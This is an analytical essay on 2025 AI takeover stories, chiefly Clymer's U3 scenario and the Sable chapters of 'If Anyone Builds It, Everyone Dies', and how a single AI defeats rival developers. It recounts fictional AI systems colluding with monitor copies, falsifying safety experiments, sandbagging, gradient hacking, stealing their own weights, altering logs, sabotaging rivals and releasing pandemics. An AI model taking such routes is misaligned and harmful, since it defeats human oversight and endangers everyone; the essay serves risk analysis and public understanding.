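# AI takeover stories of 2025 in which one system prevails over many developers

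## Why rival developers are a difficulty for takeover stories

An AI takeover story is a step-by-step fictional account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains control of the world against human wishes. Most people who write these stories work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. They write them because readers ask how a computer program could actually take over, and they usually aim to show that a takeover is conceivable, not to forecast events. Two long examples came out in 2025. The first is "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" by Joshua Clymer. Faggella's *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First* introduces Clymer as a safety researcher at Redwood Research who previously worked at METR, which evaluates AI models. The second takes up three chapters of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate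 Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Some takeover stories are meant as predictions, not only as conceivable scenarios. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a forecast with two scenarios that start from the same branch. Inference Magazine complained in a review that it reads like a "backwards rationalisation" of an ending chosen in advance. The complaint could apply to any takeover story, since a writer who knows the ending can pick details to suit it. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 against stories built from many details, any one of which could go wrong. If a plot has twenty independent steps and each is 90% likely, the whole plot has about a 12% chance of coming true. A story can therefore be a poor prediction and still show a possible route to takeover, provided that every step holds up, including what happens to the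 other AI developers.

In these stories, an AI system is misaligned if it has goals that its makers did not intend and would not accept. A system's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, so an AI can escape by copying its own weights to outside computers, and a spy can steal a competitor's system by copying a file. A rival is another AI developer or that developer's AI system. A lead is how far ahead one developer is, measured in months of progress.

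### The lone-agent picture

Older writing on AI risk mostly assumed that one AI system acts on the world and that no other AI system of comparable ability affects the outcome. This lone-agent picture grew out of an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machines would find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace.

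That definition doesn't require a single winner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI able to stand in for human researchers will compress decades of progress into years or months, but it doesn't mention one machine doing all the work. The idea that an explosion would produce a single winner came largely from Yudkowsky, in writings that *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025) dates mostly to the years from 2005 to 2008. He defended it at length against the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, in an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.)

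Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted tools that would help his team build better tools, and he had a head start of many years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart failed because most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If so, a small team with a self-improving AI may well fail for the same reason.

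Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how much of the production process is part of the thing being improved. Engelbart still needed outsiders for his chips and electricity, so better software sped up only a small part of what his progress depended on. When an AI does AI research, the research process is part of the system being improved, so each gain helps produce the next and the growth compounds in one place.

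Yudkowsky argued that races grow less stable as the competitors bring more of their supply chain and research in-house, even when all of them start level. He illustrated this with a scenario he did not expect to happen, in which human minds run as software at ten thousand times the speed of a brain. If one group reached this point a day before everyone else, its digital researchers would live through roughly a year in the first hour. If they used that year to make themselves ten times faster, the second hour would give them ten years. Even without that speed-up, a day's lead would amount to about 27 years of work.

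Speed alone does not produce a single winner, because competitors might share or copy each improvement. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, addressed this by pointing to the state of AI at the time. Researchers built their programs to very different designs, and what one program had learned was of almost no direct use to another. Improvements to a program's code would be just as hard to transfer. He therefore concluded that "a single coherent cognitive system" would likely take off. He represented the choice facing a system with such a lead as two payoffs, 10 for sharing technology and trading and 1,000 for taking over the universe. He called the result a first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly on whichever mind takes off first.

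Yudkowsky did consider the case of many AIs. He wrote in a comment that if several unfriendly projects kept pace and traded with one another, they might reach a compromise, take off together and "eat the biosphere". So even in 2008, he thought a lone agent was only the most likely form of the disaster, and that humans could lose without one.

Hanson never accepted the pace. He listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks of information and shared technical standards, and observed that isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups do too and stay ahead. In an exchange that bears directly on the stories of 2025, Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years, the same span as in Clymer's title. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered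 that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the lone-agent picture its standard vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one chapter, he asks whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He calls a lead in technology and other resources a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is large enough to allow complete world domination. A project that used this advantage might form what he calls a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

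Katja Grace (2014) summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 7*. In the historical cases Bostrom examines, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. Whether such a lead is enough depends on how fast the new technology improves once it gets going. A competitor may lose even after its own intelligence explosion has begun. Suppose capability doubles every month at the start and every day near the end. A project that stays two weeks behind then trails by a factor of about 1.4 at the start and about 16,000 at the end.

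Grace's post also includes an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better method still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it tends to sell or lease its technology, which is worth more at scale. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a leap was conceivable but unlikely.

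Outproducing the world may be the wrong test, however. Readers of Grace's post cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Christiano's arithmetic leaves out help from allies, since it counts only what the group itself produces.

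Grace also cautions that an AI program could be more capable than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different parties may control its many copies. She notes that technologies usually turn out this way.

Bostrom did not assume that one project must win, and another chapter of his book deals with worlds in which several powers remain. The usual words for the two outcomes are unipolar, for a world dominated by one AI system or its owner, and multipolar, for a world shared among several of comparable power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, reduce the choice between them to three lengths of time: how long the first system needs to prepare an attack, how long the second needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind the first. In their simplest model the outcome is unipolar if

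attack time < lag + defence time.

If a second system is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to prepare a defence, it is ready 12 days before a 30-day attack would finish. If the attack takes only 10 days, the second system is too late. The value of a lead therefore depends on how long attack and defence take, and a story has to give some idea of all three times for its ending to make sense.

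### A field with several developers

By 2025 the conditions behind the lone-agent picture had changed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China were building similar systems within months of one another. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia names all five as competitors. Collier points out that the AI programs in Yudkowsky's old posts were hand-coded, each with its own architecture, whereas today's leading systems are neural networks produced by machine learning. This weakens Yudkowsky's reason for expecting improvements to stay in one place, since a training method that works for one company will probably work for the next. Companies can still keep their methods secret, but secrecy is a much weaker barrier than incompatible design. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that his argument about sharing held unless that incompatibility changed drastically.

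He was also right to doubt that the world would fill up with narrow specialist AIs that could match a human being only as a group. The leading systems turned out to be general. Neither side of the 2008 debate quite described the current field, in which several general systems exist at once and share many techniques.

Collier argues that the 2025 book still makes the old assumption that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI which other systems cannot monitor or counter. She says most safety researchers are much less convinced of this. She contrasts the book with *AI 2027*, which predicts that several competing AIs will grow more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years, giving people plenty of chances to catch them.

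Rivals can also interfere before anyone has won. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to an early monopoly on nuclear weapons and imagines the United States on course to reach it three months before China. If both governments can see this coming, China has a reason to do something drastic first, such as bombing American data centres, so a short lead may be more dangerous to the country that holds it than no lead.

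A story with one winner, set in such a field, has to say what became of everyone else. The possible answers are few:

- The winner was too far ahead for any rival to catch up in time.
- The winner sabotaged the rival projects.
- The winner replaced the rival systems or absorbed them.
- Rivals saw what was happening and gave warnings, which people ignored.
- The rival systems made common cause with the winner.

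Takeover stories deal with rival developers in several ways, which a writer can combine. Clymer's system, U3, comes from a laboratory four months ahead of its competitors. Sable, the system in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, escapes from the company that built it and sabotages rival companies. Other stories keep a second system active until the end, as *AI 2027* does when the leading American AI makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart.

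## The U3 story: a laboratory four months ahead of its competitors

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Clymer, 2025) follows one AI system, U3, from its training at an American company to its control of the planet. The story appeared in early 2025 as a post on the forum LessWrong and a thread on X. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, combines an audio version of the story with an interview of Clymer by Lukas Petersson. The audio version calls the company OpenMind. Petersson takes it to be OpenAI, and Clymer doesn't correct him. Clymer thought that if someone built AI by the end of 2025 that could compete with humans, OpenAI was quite likely to be first. If it took longer, he said, it was impossible to tell who would win.

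### How Clymer presents the story

Clymer calls the story his "worst nightmare" and says that it isn't a prediction. He doesn't expect AI to progress as quickly or be as hard to control as in the story. He has long worked on scenarios of this kind. His METR staff page, *Josh Clymer*, lists his former job there as threat modelling, which means investigating how AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. He wrote this scenario as fiction because he thinks people won't believe in an AI takeover until they can picture one.

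In the interview he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, and the chance that AI would become broadly competitive with humans within a year at about 30%. If both came true, he expected events to go roughly as in the story. The 40% covers all kinds of AI takeover, including slower and quite different ones, so the U3 story must be much less likely.

The story moves fast because Clymer extrapolated the trend in how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. He said that agents had gone from two-minute tasks to two-hour tasks in about a year, at a 50% success rate, and that if the trend held, they would match a software contractor about a year later. He admitted that one year of data was limited evidence.

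Nearly all of the story's dates have now passed. The main events run from February 2025 to January 2027, and U3 attacks in the middle of 2026. No such attack happened, but an earlier step, U3's escape from the company that built it, did have a real counterpart. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. U3 is far more capable than those agents and far better at hiding.

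### Why OpenMind does not slow down

The story opens in February 2025, when OpenMind has just released U2, a model that can operate a computer. OpenMind trains U2's successor, U3, with reinforcement learning. It generates thousands of programming and mathematics problems, lets the model reason until it reaches an answer, and strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Researchers around the world know by 2025 that this method works, and the next step is to spend more on it. The cost of a training run at OpenMind rises from $1–10 million in 2024 to $100 million by mid-2025.

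By October 2025 U3 writes almost all of OpenMind's code. It is still poor at choosing between research ideas, so the staff train it to predict how machine learning experiments will turn out. It soon runs most experiments on its own initiative, and people look at no more than 1% of them.

OpenMind's staff also change how U3 reasons. Earlier models reasoned in ordinary words, which people could read. On complex tasks this written reasoning piles up until the model can no longer make good use of it, so the staff train U3 to reason in strings of numbers that people mostly can't interpret. Researchers at other companies increasingly do the same. Clymer said in the interview that reasoning in words may be a lot less competitive, so a company that kept it for safety could fall behind. In the story, U3's goals then drift from the ones its makers intended without anyone being able to see it.

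Some of OpenMind's safety staff suspect as much, but they have little evidence. U3 says the right things when they question it, and their lie detectors don't go off. Clymer puts two American companies four months behind OpenMind, one that Elon Musk has named after his child and one called Arthropodic, a joke on Anthropic. A Chinese company modelled on DeepSeek is seven months behind. OpenMind therefore has little time to take stock or to persuade anyone else to do so. Just by being close behind, these companies make a pause look hard to justify when the case for it is a suspicion that no test confirms.

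Meanwhile, U3 improves itself. OpenMind measures it by how quickly it does difficult research tasks compared with human experts. At first, U3 is like a top researcher working at ten times normal speed, and the company runs the equivalent of a thousand of them. Within a few weeks it reaches 20 times expert speed, and a few weeks after that, 100 times. At that speed, a single copy of U3 could do about 33 years of an expert's work in the four months that separate OpenMind from its American competitors. The managers consider that lead too short to risk a pause.

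U3 first acts against the company in March 2026. Until then, OpenMind has kept it in check with staged rebellions, in which staff have U3 produce treacherous behaviour and see whether other copies of U3, serving as monitors, report it. This stops working once U3 can signal to the monitors that a plot is real, because they then stay quiet. A competitor's system might have been a better monitor, since it would have had no loyalty to the plotters, but OpenMind would have had to let it see the company's most valuable secrets.

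Free of supervision, U3 installs malware throughout OpenMind's data centres. It estimates that people would need nearly six months to clean up the damage if they discovered it. OpenMind is four months ahead, so a six-month stop would put it two months behind its American competitors and leave it only one month ahead of the Chinese company. Clymer writes that OpenMind is unlikely to accept this delay "given the proximity of its competitors". In the interview he described the result as hard power, because U3 has leverage over the company before anyone there knows that anything is wrong. U3 also plants false evidence of an outside hacker. If anyone finds the malware, U3 can claim that the hacker corrupted it and offer to help with the repairs, which would give OpenMind an excuse to carry on.

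The six-month figure assumes that people do all the work. A trustworthy AI system could presumably do it much faster, but OpenMind doesn't have one, and U3 now decides what the safety researchers see. It falsifies their experiments to make good methods of reading an AI's thoughts look worthless and bad ones look like breakthroughs.

### Foreign governments steal U3

Late in 2025 the Israeli intelligence service, the Mossad, steals several of OpenMind's earlier models. It can't get U3, because U3 has taken charge of the company's security and closed the gaps by reading every log and watching the security camera footage. After March 2026, U3 quietly stops this work and passes a compressed copy of itself to a Mossad informant at OpenMind. Within months, copies are running in government data centres in Israel, China and Russia. As U3 did at OpenMind, they start by making themselves useful and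 waiting patiently until their new owners depend on them.

The Russian copy also gets onto the internet, from a server its new owners set up in a hurry. It earns money through remote jobs, financial trades and scams, and spends all of it on computing power. In a few months it has the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI, spread around the world in clusters small enough to avoid attention. The clusters handle work that needs a fast connection to the outside world, while more capable copies in OpenMind's data centres do the rest and send them orders.

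Anyone who steals the model gets a system that is working for U3, whereas a stolen model would normally make the race closer by letting the thief catch up at once. China is the clearest case, since it's home to the company seven months behind OpenMind and its government now runs a copy of U3 too. A growing share of American and Chinese AI systems have the same goals, although American officials still treat China as the main competitor and the race between countries is as close as ever.

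This works only if the copies stay loyal to one another. Clymer explains why they would inside OpenMind, where the staff carry U3's memories over from each version to the next because this improves performance, and the hidden goals carry over too. He doesn't explain why the foreign copies would stay loyal. A government that stole U3 might well retrain it for its own purposes, but no scene in the story shows anyone trying.

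### Claudius accuses U3 of misalignment

Clymer declares humanity's defeat surprisingly early in the story, while U3 is still spreading. In the interview, he placed the turning point at about the same stage, when a misaligned superintelligence controls its own data centre and thinks a hundred times faster than people. By then, no other company's AI system has done anything in the story.

He then interrupts the story to say that he found it hard to go on. He was 22, had not seriously studied biology since high school, and was trying to write the plans of a superintelligence. He compares U3 to a chess grandmaster who is also a queen up, and says his guesses about how it would win are "probably wildly off". The other AI systems first act in the part of the story after this warning.

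That part begins in February 2026. An order from the US president requires safeguards for any AI that can compete with humans. The National Security Agency has to test companies' security, and government employees have to join the teams that supervise training. OpenMind moves its most advanced work into a secret unit of fewer than 20 people to stop its methods from leaking to competitors. Some large companies, including Amazon and Meta, give up on building superintelligence and make their money by running other companies' AI for customers.

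The government doesn't merge the companies that remain. When Petersson asked about a national project like the Manhattan Project, Clymer said he would join it but thought it unlikely, at least if AI progressed quickly. He said the companies' technical systems are too different. He could imagine AI agents making a merger easier later, but by then people might no longer be doing most of the work.

The public knows little of this and sees only Nova, an assistant that OpenMind deliberately slows down. The United States and China also agree not to deploy AI much more capable than Nova, except for military purposes and small research programmes. The agreement still lets them build stronger systems in private, so it does not hold U3 back. It also means that very few people outside OpenMind have any experience of a system like U3.

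Other companies' AI systems notice that something is wrong. Some are misaligned themselves, but the aligned ones warn, correctly, that OpenMind's lie detectors don't work. Claudius, Arthropodic's chatbot, goes further and accuses U3 of being secretly misaligned. It is also right, but officials dismiss the accusation, reasoning that companies lagging behind OpenMind have every incentive to call it reckless and slow it down. The officials also regard the science as unsettled and are determined that America should win.

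Their suspicion is reasonable, because Arthropodic is four months behind and would gain a great deal if OpenMind had to stop. But Arthropodic would have this motive whether or not the accusation was true, so the motive can't settle the matter. Claudius is right but can't prove it, because the officials would need a test by someone with no stake in the result, and U3 already controls the outcome of every experiment at OpenMind.

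Clymer's remarks about Anthropic in the interview make the officials' problem look even harder. He admires the company and hopes it would tell the world if its own AI ever hacked its data centre. But he said that a responsible AI company behaves much like an irresponsible one in the early stages, since both want to move fast and acquire computing power and influence, and that their behaviour would diverge only near the end. Until then, he thinks, the best sign of good faith is that a company employs many people on safety work with no immediate commercial use. An official who had watched Arthropodic race for years would have little else to judge it by.

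The officials get other warnings. Late in 2025 a whistleblower at OpenMind prompts a headline about an uncontrollable, godlike AI, and many readers take it for a conspiracy theory. The press also reports that an AI agent was caught hacking Arthropodic's computers. This worries the public, but Clymer doesn't say whether anyone connects it with Claudius's accusation. In the interview he doubted that whistleblowers would change much if they could only say they were frightened, because people would assume they had always been pessimists. He expected a far stronger reaction to a concrete event, such as AI agents taking over a company's whole research cluster. The break-in at Arthropodic is the closest thing to this that the public hears about, and the government carries on as before.

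Systems that failed to persuade anyone are still a danger to U3, so it breaks into other companies' data centres from outside and replaces Claudius and other opponents with imitations that share its goals. In the story, nobody would notice the swap. Arthropodic still appears to be in the race with its own system, but that system has stopped complaining about U3. Clymer doesn't explain how an imitation would get past the engineers who work with the original every day, and whether this is plausible depends on how well such companies could defend themselves.

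### Why U3 attacks early

U3's progress slows during 2026. Once it reaches around 1,000 times the speed of a human expert, it finds few further improvements to its software. Clymer describes this as a plateau that other countries are also approaching. Once several systems reach it, the number of chips each one controls will matter more than the quality of its software.

While U3 is speeding up, a competitor that stays four months behind falls further back in capability, as in Bostrom's argument about leads. Once U3 reaches its plateau, the competitor keeps improving and can catch up in about four months. U3's advantage is greatest around the time it reaches the plateau, and each month it waits after that helps its competitors. It will then also have to compete for chips. It secretly owns only a modest number, though it can use OpenMind's data centres as long as nobody finds out.

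In the interview, Clymer gave two reasons for U3 to hurry. Each day makes it more likely that people at OpenMind will discover the misalignment and try to replace U3 with another system. Each day also brings new AI competitors closer. For example, he said systems in training at DeepSeek might be competitive within a few months. The story emphasizes the second reason. In it, U3's rivals grow more capable and more numerous every day, and U3 has to act before they do.

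The dates fit this reasoning fairly well. U3 turns against OpenMind in March 2026 and attacks the world that summer. If the American competitors stayed exactly four months behind, they would reach U3's March level in July. The story's calendar is inconsistent, with the war starting in July and the pandemic starting two weeks later, in June. On either date, U3 attacks at about the time the nearest competitors could have systems as capable as U3 was when it took over OpenMind's data centres. Clymer doesn't point this out, and he may not have planned it.

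U3 is already the most useful system in the world, and it could gain power more slowly and less violently by waiting for governments to put it in charge of their armed forces and for companies to make it the centre of the economy. Clymer writes that U3 would have preferred less violence, but it rejects this route because human institutions decide too slowly. Instead, it uses forged intelligence to start a war between the United States and China, then releases an engineered pandemic that leaves only 3% of humanity alive by January 2027.

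In this story, competition between AI systems makes things worse for people in two ways. It stops OpenMind from pausing when its staff have doubts, and it gives U3 a reason to attack while people still have most of the physical power. Without competitors, U3 could have waited, and people would have had more time to discover its intentions. People often hope for the opposite effect, that competing AI systems will protect them by keeping one another in check.

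### The rival systems that U3 left alone

U3 never defeats all of the other AI systems. Some of them defend their data centres so well that U3 decides an attack isn't worth the risk. Clymer doesn't say what the risk is. The defenders must be close to U3 in ability if the risk is losing the fight, but they could be much weaker and merely watchful if the risk is that a failed break-in would expose U3.

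In the interview, Petersson asked whether two very strong AI systems, one aligned and the other misaligned, might exist at the same time. Clymer said he expected this because so many people are building AI systems. He thought companies that tried hard to prevent misalignment had a good chance of succeeding, and called this his main reason for optimism.

Petersson then asked whether the good systems could cancel out the bad ones, or whether AI would be like nuclear weapons, where having your own doesn't physically stop anyone else's. Clymer thought AI systems could do a lot to defend against other AI systems. An aligned superintelligence could break into a data centre where someone was training a weaker, misaligned system, then swap the model for another or tamper with the training data to make the model aligned. He added that only a nation state could do this. U3 does the same to Claudius,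 with the roles reversed, and the tactic favours whichever system is ahead, whatever its goals.

He also suggested that an intelligence agency could use an AI system to track shipments of dangerous equipment, watch suspicious start-ups, and raise the alarm if a misaligned AI seemed to be behind one. He preferred this to regulation, which is slow and which some countries barely enforce. Spying would be a good way to catch U3, which prepares its attack through start-ups with real employees and boards of directors. But officials had already ignored an alarm from Claudius because of who Claudius worked for. They might take a warning from their own government's system more seriously, which would help if that system wasn't a copy of U3.

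In the story, the surviving systems do none of these things. After the pandemic begins, analysts in makeshift shelters search satellite data for U3's hidden bases, and Clymer doesn't mention any AI system helping them. The old armed forces lose partly because they can't find experts to repair their equipment or build more. An AI that could keep U3 out of a data centre could presumably have supplied some of that expertise. It might also have shown governments which of U3's bases were decoys.

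The war could explain why it didn't. It destroys data centres in China and may have hit American ones as well. Any that survived would run short of electricity, spare parts and staff as the economy collapsed. U3 had stockpiled batteries, chips and machinery at bases on every major continent, but a system that did only what its makers intended would probably have had no such reserves. This explanation would fit the rest of the plot, in which U3 destroys modern society because it expects to rebuild faster than anyone else. But Clymer doesn't state it, and it doesn't cover the months before the attack, when the defended systems still had power and staff and were growing stronger every day.

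At the end, only U3's human soldiers mention other AI systems. As they gather up the survivors, they tell them that other systems would have done the same if U3 had not, and that those systems had "colder, more alien goals". Clymer calls this "a partial truth", meant to make people accept their new rulers. It may be true of the misaligned systems, but it leaves out the aligned ones, which had tried to warn people about U3.

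## The Sable story: one company's system escapes and sabotages the others

Clymer gives U3's competitors capable AI systems of their own. Some of them see through U3, and some defend their data centres too well for it to attack. Sable, the AI in chapters 7 to 9 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), meets no such opponent, and no other AI system in those chapters is as clever. Its competitors are companies and laboratories that could build an equally clever system if they had enough time, and Sable sets out to stop them.

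AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adapted the story for a 40-minute video in 2026. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages from the book and explains why the video departs from them. The video leaves out the inventions that put Sable ahead, which makes the competitors harder to dispose of.

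### Three inventions and one night

The story begins in the near future at an AI company called Galvanic, which has just finished training Sable. Three inventions set Sable apart from earlier models. It has a lasting memory, so it retains what it learns, as a person does. It performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. It talks in English but reasons mostly in numbers, as U3 does, using vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers each. The book introduces these features on pages 117 to 119 and traces the last of them to discoveries in late 2024.

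The parallel scaling law is the main cause of the leap. Running an ordinary model on more machines means running more copies of it, which get through more work but are no smarter than a single copy. Sable's machines think as one, and the book compares them to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". Sable's ability therefore depends on how many machines it has, and it can jump in one evening if someone switches on enough of them. The training method is so new that nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what the finished system will be able to do, and competitors have even less information.

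Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that AI models use, for 16 hours. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that Sable produces more than a trillion vectors in that time, at a hundred per second on each GPU (p. 119). If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think that many words.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined digital minds that could do about 27 years of work in a day. Sable's night comes to 14,000 years on paper, about 500 times as much. But that total adds up thoughts that run side by side, and some problems can't be split up like that because each step depends on the one before. A competitor with the same method and as many chips could also do 14,000 years of thinking in a night, so Galvanic is ahead only as long as nobody else has the method.

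The official purpose of the run is to solve a large set of mathematics problems that Galvanic gives Sable, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when the book appeared. Sable assigns about 13,000 of its parallel trains of thought to the problems and uses the rest to acquire knowledge and improve its own methods of thinking, which Galvanic never asked it to do. Sable's training, which included games, puzzles and exercises in deception, strengthened a general tendency to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently.

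Galvanic has trained Sable not to try to escape, using half a dozen clever tricks that its staff have tested on earlier models. After about an hour, however, Sable has thought so much about how to think that it is reasoning in what amounts to a new language. The book compares the change to the difference between science and folk theory, where the ideas differ as well as the words (pp. 121–123). The monitoring system learned to recognise dangerous thoughts in their old form and misses them in the new one.

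Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants if it were free. It has no direct access to the internet, so it uses the training process instead. It knows that the next day Galvanic will apply gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to make reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. While Sable works on a problem, it keeps repeating the thoughts that it wants its future copies to have. If it then solves the problem, gradient descent strengthens those thoughts along with the reasoning that produced the answer. The book calls this a much more sophisticated version of something that Anthropic's Claude tried in 2024 (p. 128).

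Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it solves only some of the more modest problems because a proof would attract too much attention. Every other laboratory would also have learned that Galvanic had found something worth copying. The engineers arrive in the morning to pleasing but unremarkable results. In Clymer's story, the competitors know that they are racing against a company some months ahead of them, whereas here even Galvanic doesn't know how far ahead it is.

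### The escape, and a smaller Sable

The engineers apply gradient descent and unknowingly build Sable's plan into every future copy. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. On the customers' networks, the copies recall the plan and begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, an eight-terabyte file, from Galvanic. The book suggests several ways they might do this, such as exploiting corporate spies or hiding the data in legitimate file transfers, without settling on one. It also leaves open how Sable obtains 2,000 GPUs of its own, which might come from cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail or a diverted server farm.

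From then on, an unmonitored central copy directs all the others. It has a hundredth of the chips Sable had on its first night, so by the story's own scaling law it should be much less clever than Sable was then. A large company could easily have far more computing power. Sable has secrecy, a plan and copies in many places, but it isn't yet strong enough to ignore the companies that made its kind of system possible.

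Sable would like to fix this by improving itself, as U3 does, but it faces the same difficulty that people have with AI. Gradient descent would change its goals along with its abilities, and it isn't clever enough to redesign its own mind by hand. A better version of Sable might want something else, which would make it a competitor. Clymer avoids this problem by having U3's goals carry over from one version to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares have it hold Sable back for most of the story, so Sable has to deal with its competitors before its intelligence explosion.

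Meanwhile, Galvanic is preparing a cheaper model called Sable-mini by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. On page 136, copies of Sable break into Galvanic, replace the finished weights with weights that Sable designed, and alter the logs to hide the intrusion. Galvanic then releases Sable's version to the public as its own model. A later Galvanic model could otherwise have been Sable's most dangerous competitor, because Galvanic is the only company that has all three inventions.

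Sable can now monitor every person on Earth and keep a file on each. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams and take remote freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to pass the interviews. Sable influences lobbyists and social media algorithms, supplies criminal organisations with software, and has a human helper set up advanced robots in a remote barn. Most of this is preparation, and nobody yet has reason to connect any of it with Galvanic.

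### Rival projects become the main concern

After another three months, Sable worries most that someone else will build a competing AI. It corrupts rival companies' training runs, creates scandals around the companies, turns their researchers against them, and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. A ruined training run wastes months of work on some of the most expensive equipment in the world, and quarrels drive away the researchers who could repeat the run. Chip flaws could affect every company that buys from the factory, including some that Sable hasn't heard of.

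These methods only need to delay the others. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, they lengthen the lag between the first system and the second. U3 wins by attacking early, but Sable needs much longer, so it keeps the others from catching up. Galvanic's head start may have been quite short, and after about the first five months Sable has to create the rest of its lead itself.

For that to work, the companies have to keep mistaking sabotage for bad luck. Training runs do fail for ordinary reasons, and researchers do fall out with their employers. If the problems became too frequent, a company would probably suspect a competitor or a foreign government before an AI. But the more companies there are, the more often Sable has to succeed without getting caught. The flawed chips are also a problem for Sable, which needs good chips too. It would have to know which ones were bad, or choose flaws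 that spoiled training without harming finished models.

Sable can't corrupt training runs at some military laboratories as it does elsewhere, because their networks are air-gapped, with no connection to the outside world. It might still interfere through the laboratories' chip supply or their researchers' lives outside work. But it can't be sure of stopping them, and it would be in serious trouble if one of them built a system as capable as itself.

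Sable therefore looks for a way to weaken human control without destroying the power stations, factories and data centres it still depends on, and it causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months. In the emergency, people turn every GPU in the world over to Sable-mini to find treatments. This leaves none for training a competitor, so Sable never has to break into the isolated laboratories. If "every GPU" includes those in the military laboratories, Sable-mini has reached machines that Sable could not. The disease also kills a disproportionate number of AI researchers, because many of them attended a conference in San Francisco as it began to spread. The shortage of workers ends resistance to automation, and factories start to build humanoid robots to replace the dead.

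One other AI system seems to have opposed the disaster. The authorities arrest a researcher who says his AI suggested the work that led to it, but in the logs his open-source model repeatedly warns him against that work. If the logs are genuine, he ignored a correct warning from an AI, as the officials in Clymer's story ignored Claudius. But Sable has already falsified logs at Galvanic and may have falsified these too.

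Sable becomes superintelligent only in chapter 9, three years after it left the laboratory, when it understands its own mind well enough to write a better version that keeps its memories and preferences. This intelligence explosion comes about two and a half years after Sable began to sabotage its competitors, and by then none of them can respond. Bostrom asked whether an explosion would give one project a decisive lead over the rest. Sable gains its lead before the explosion, through one strange night, theft, sabotage and mass death.

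The only equals Sable ever faces are hypothetical aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a distant civilisation might have built superintelligences that share its values. Those aliens would survive, but the galaxies Sable had already claimed would block their way.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares told it this way

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might easily have become superintelligent as a result, and the plot could have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. They think real technology sometimes advances that suddenly, as with the atomic bomb, which most of the world first heard about when one fell on Japan.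 They say such a jump would have felt less plausible in fiction.

All the sabotage happens in chapter 8, so the quicker plot would have left it out, and the other companies would have had no time to matter. That plot is simpler, but it assumes that an AI told to improve itself could reach superintelligence before anyone else responded, which Hanson spent much of 2008 disputing. The published version assumes instead that Sable could hide for months and hold back a whole industry, which a reader who agrees with Hanson about self-improvement could still find believable.

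*Part II*, the site's list of questions about the story, includes a question about why only one AI is as smart as Sable. The short answer is "In part because it's realistic." Yudkowsky and Soares allow elsewhere that there could be many AIs, and they warn in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that these AIs might collude.

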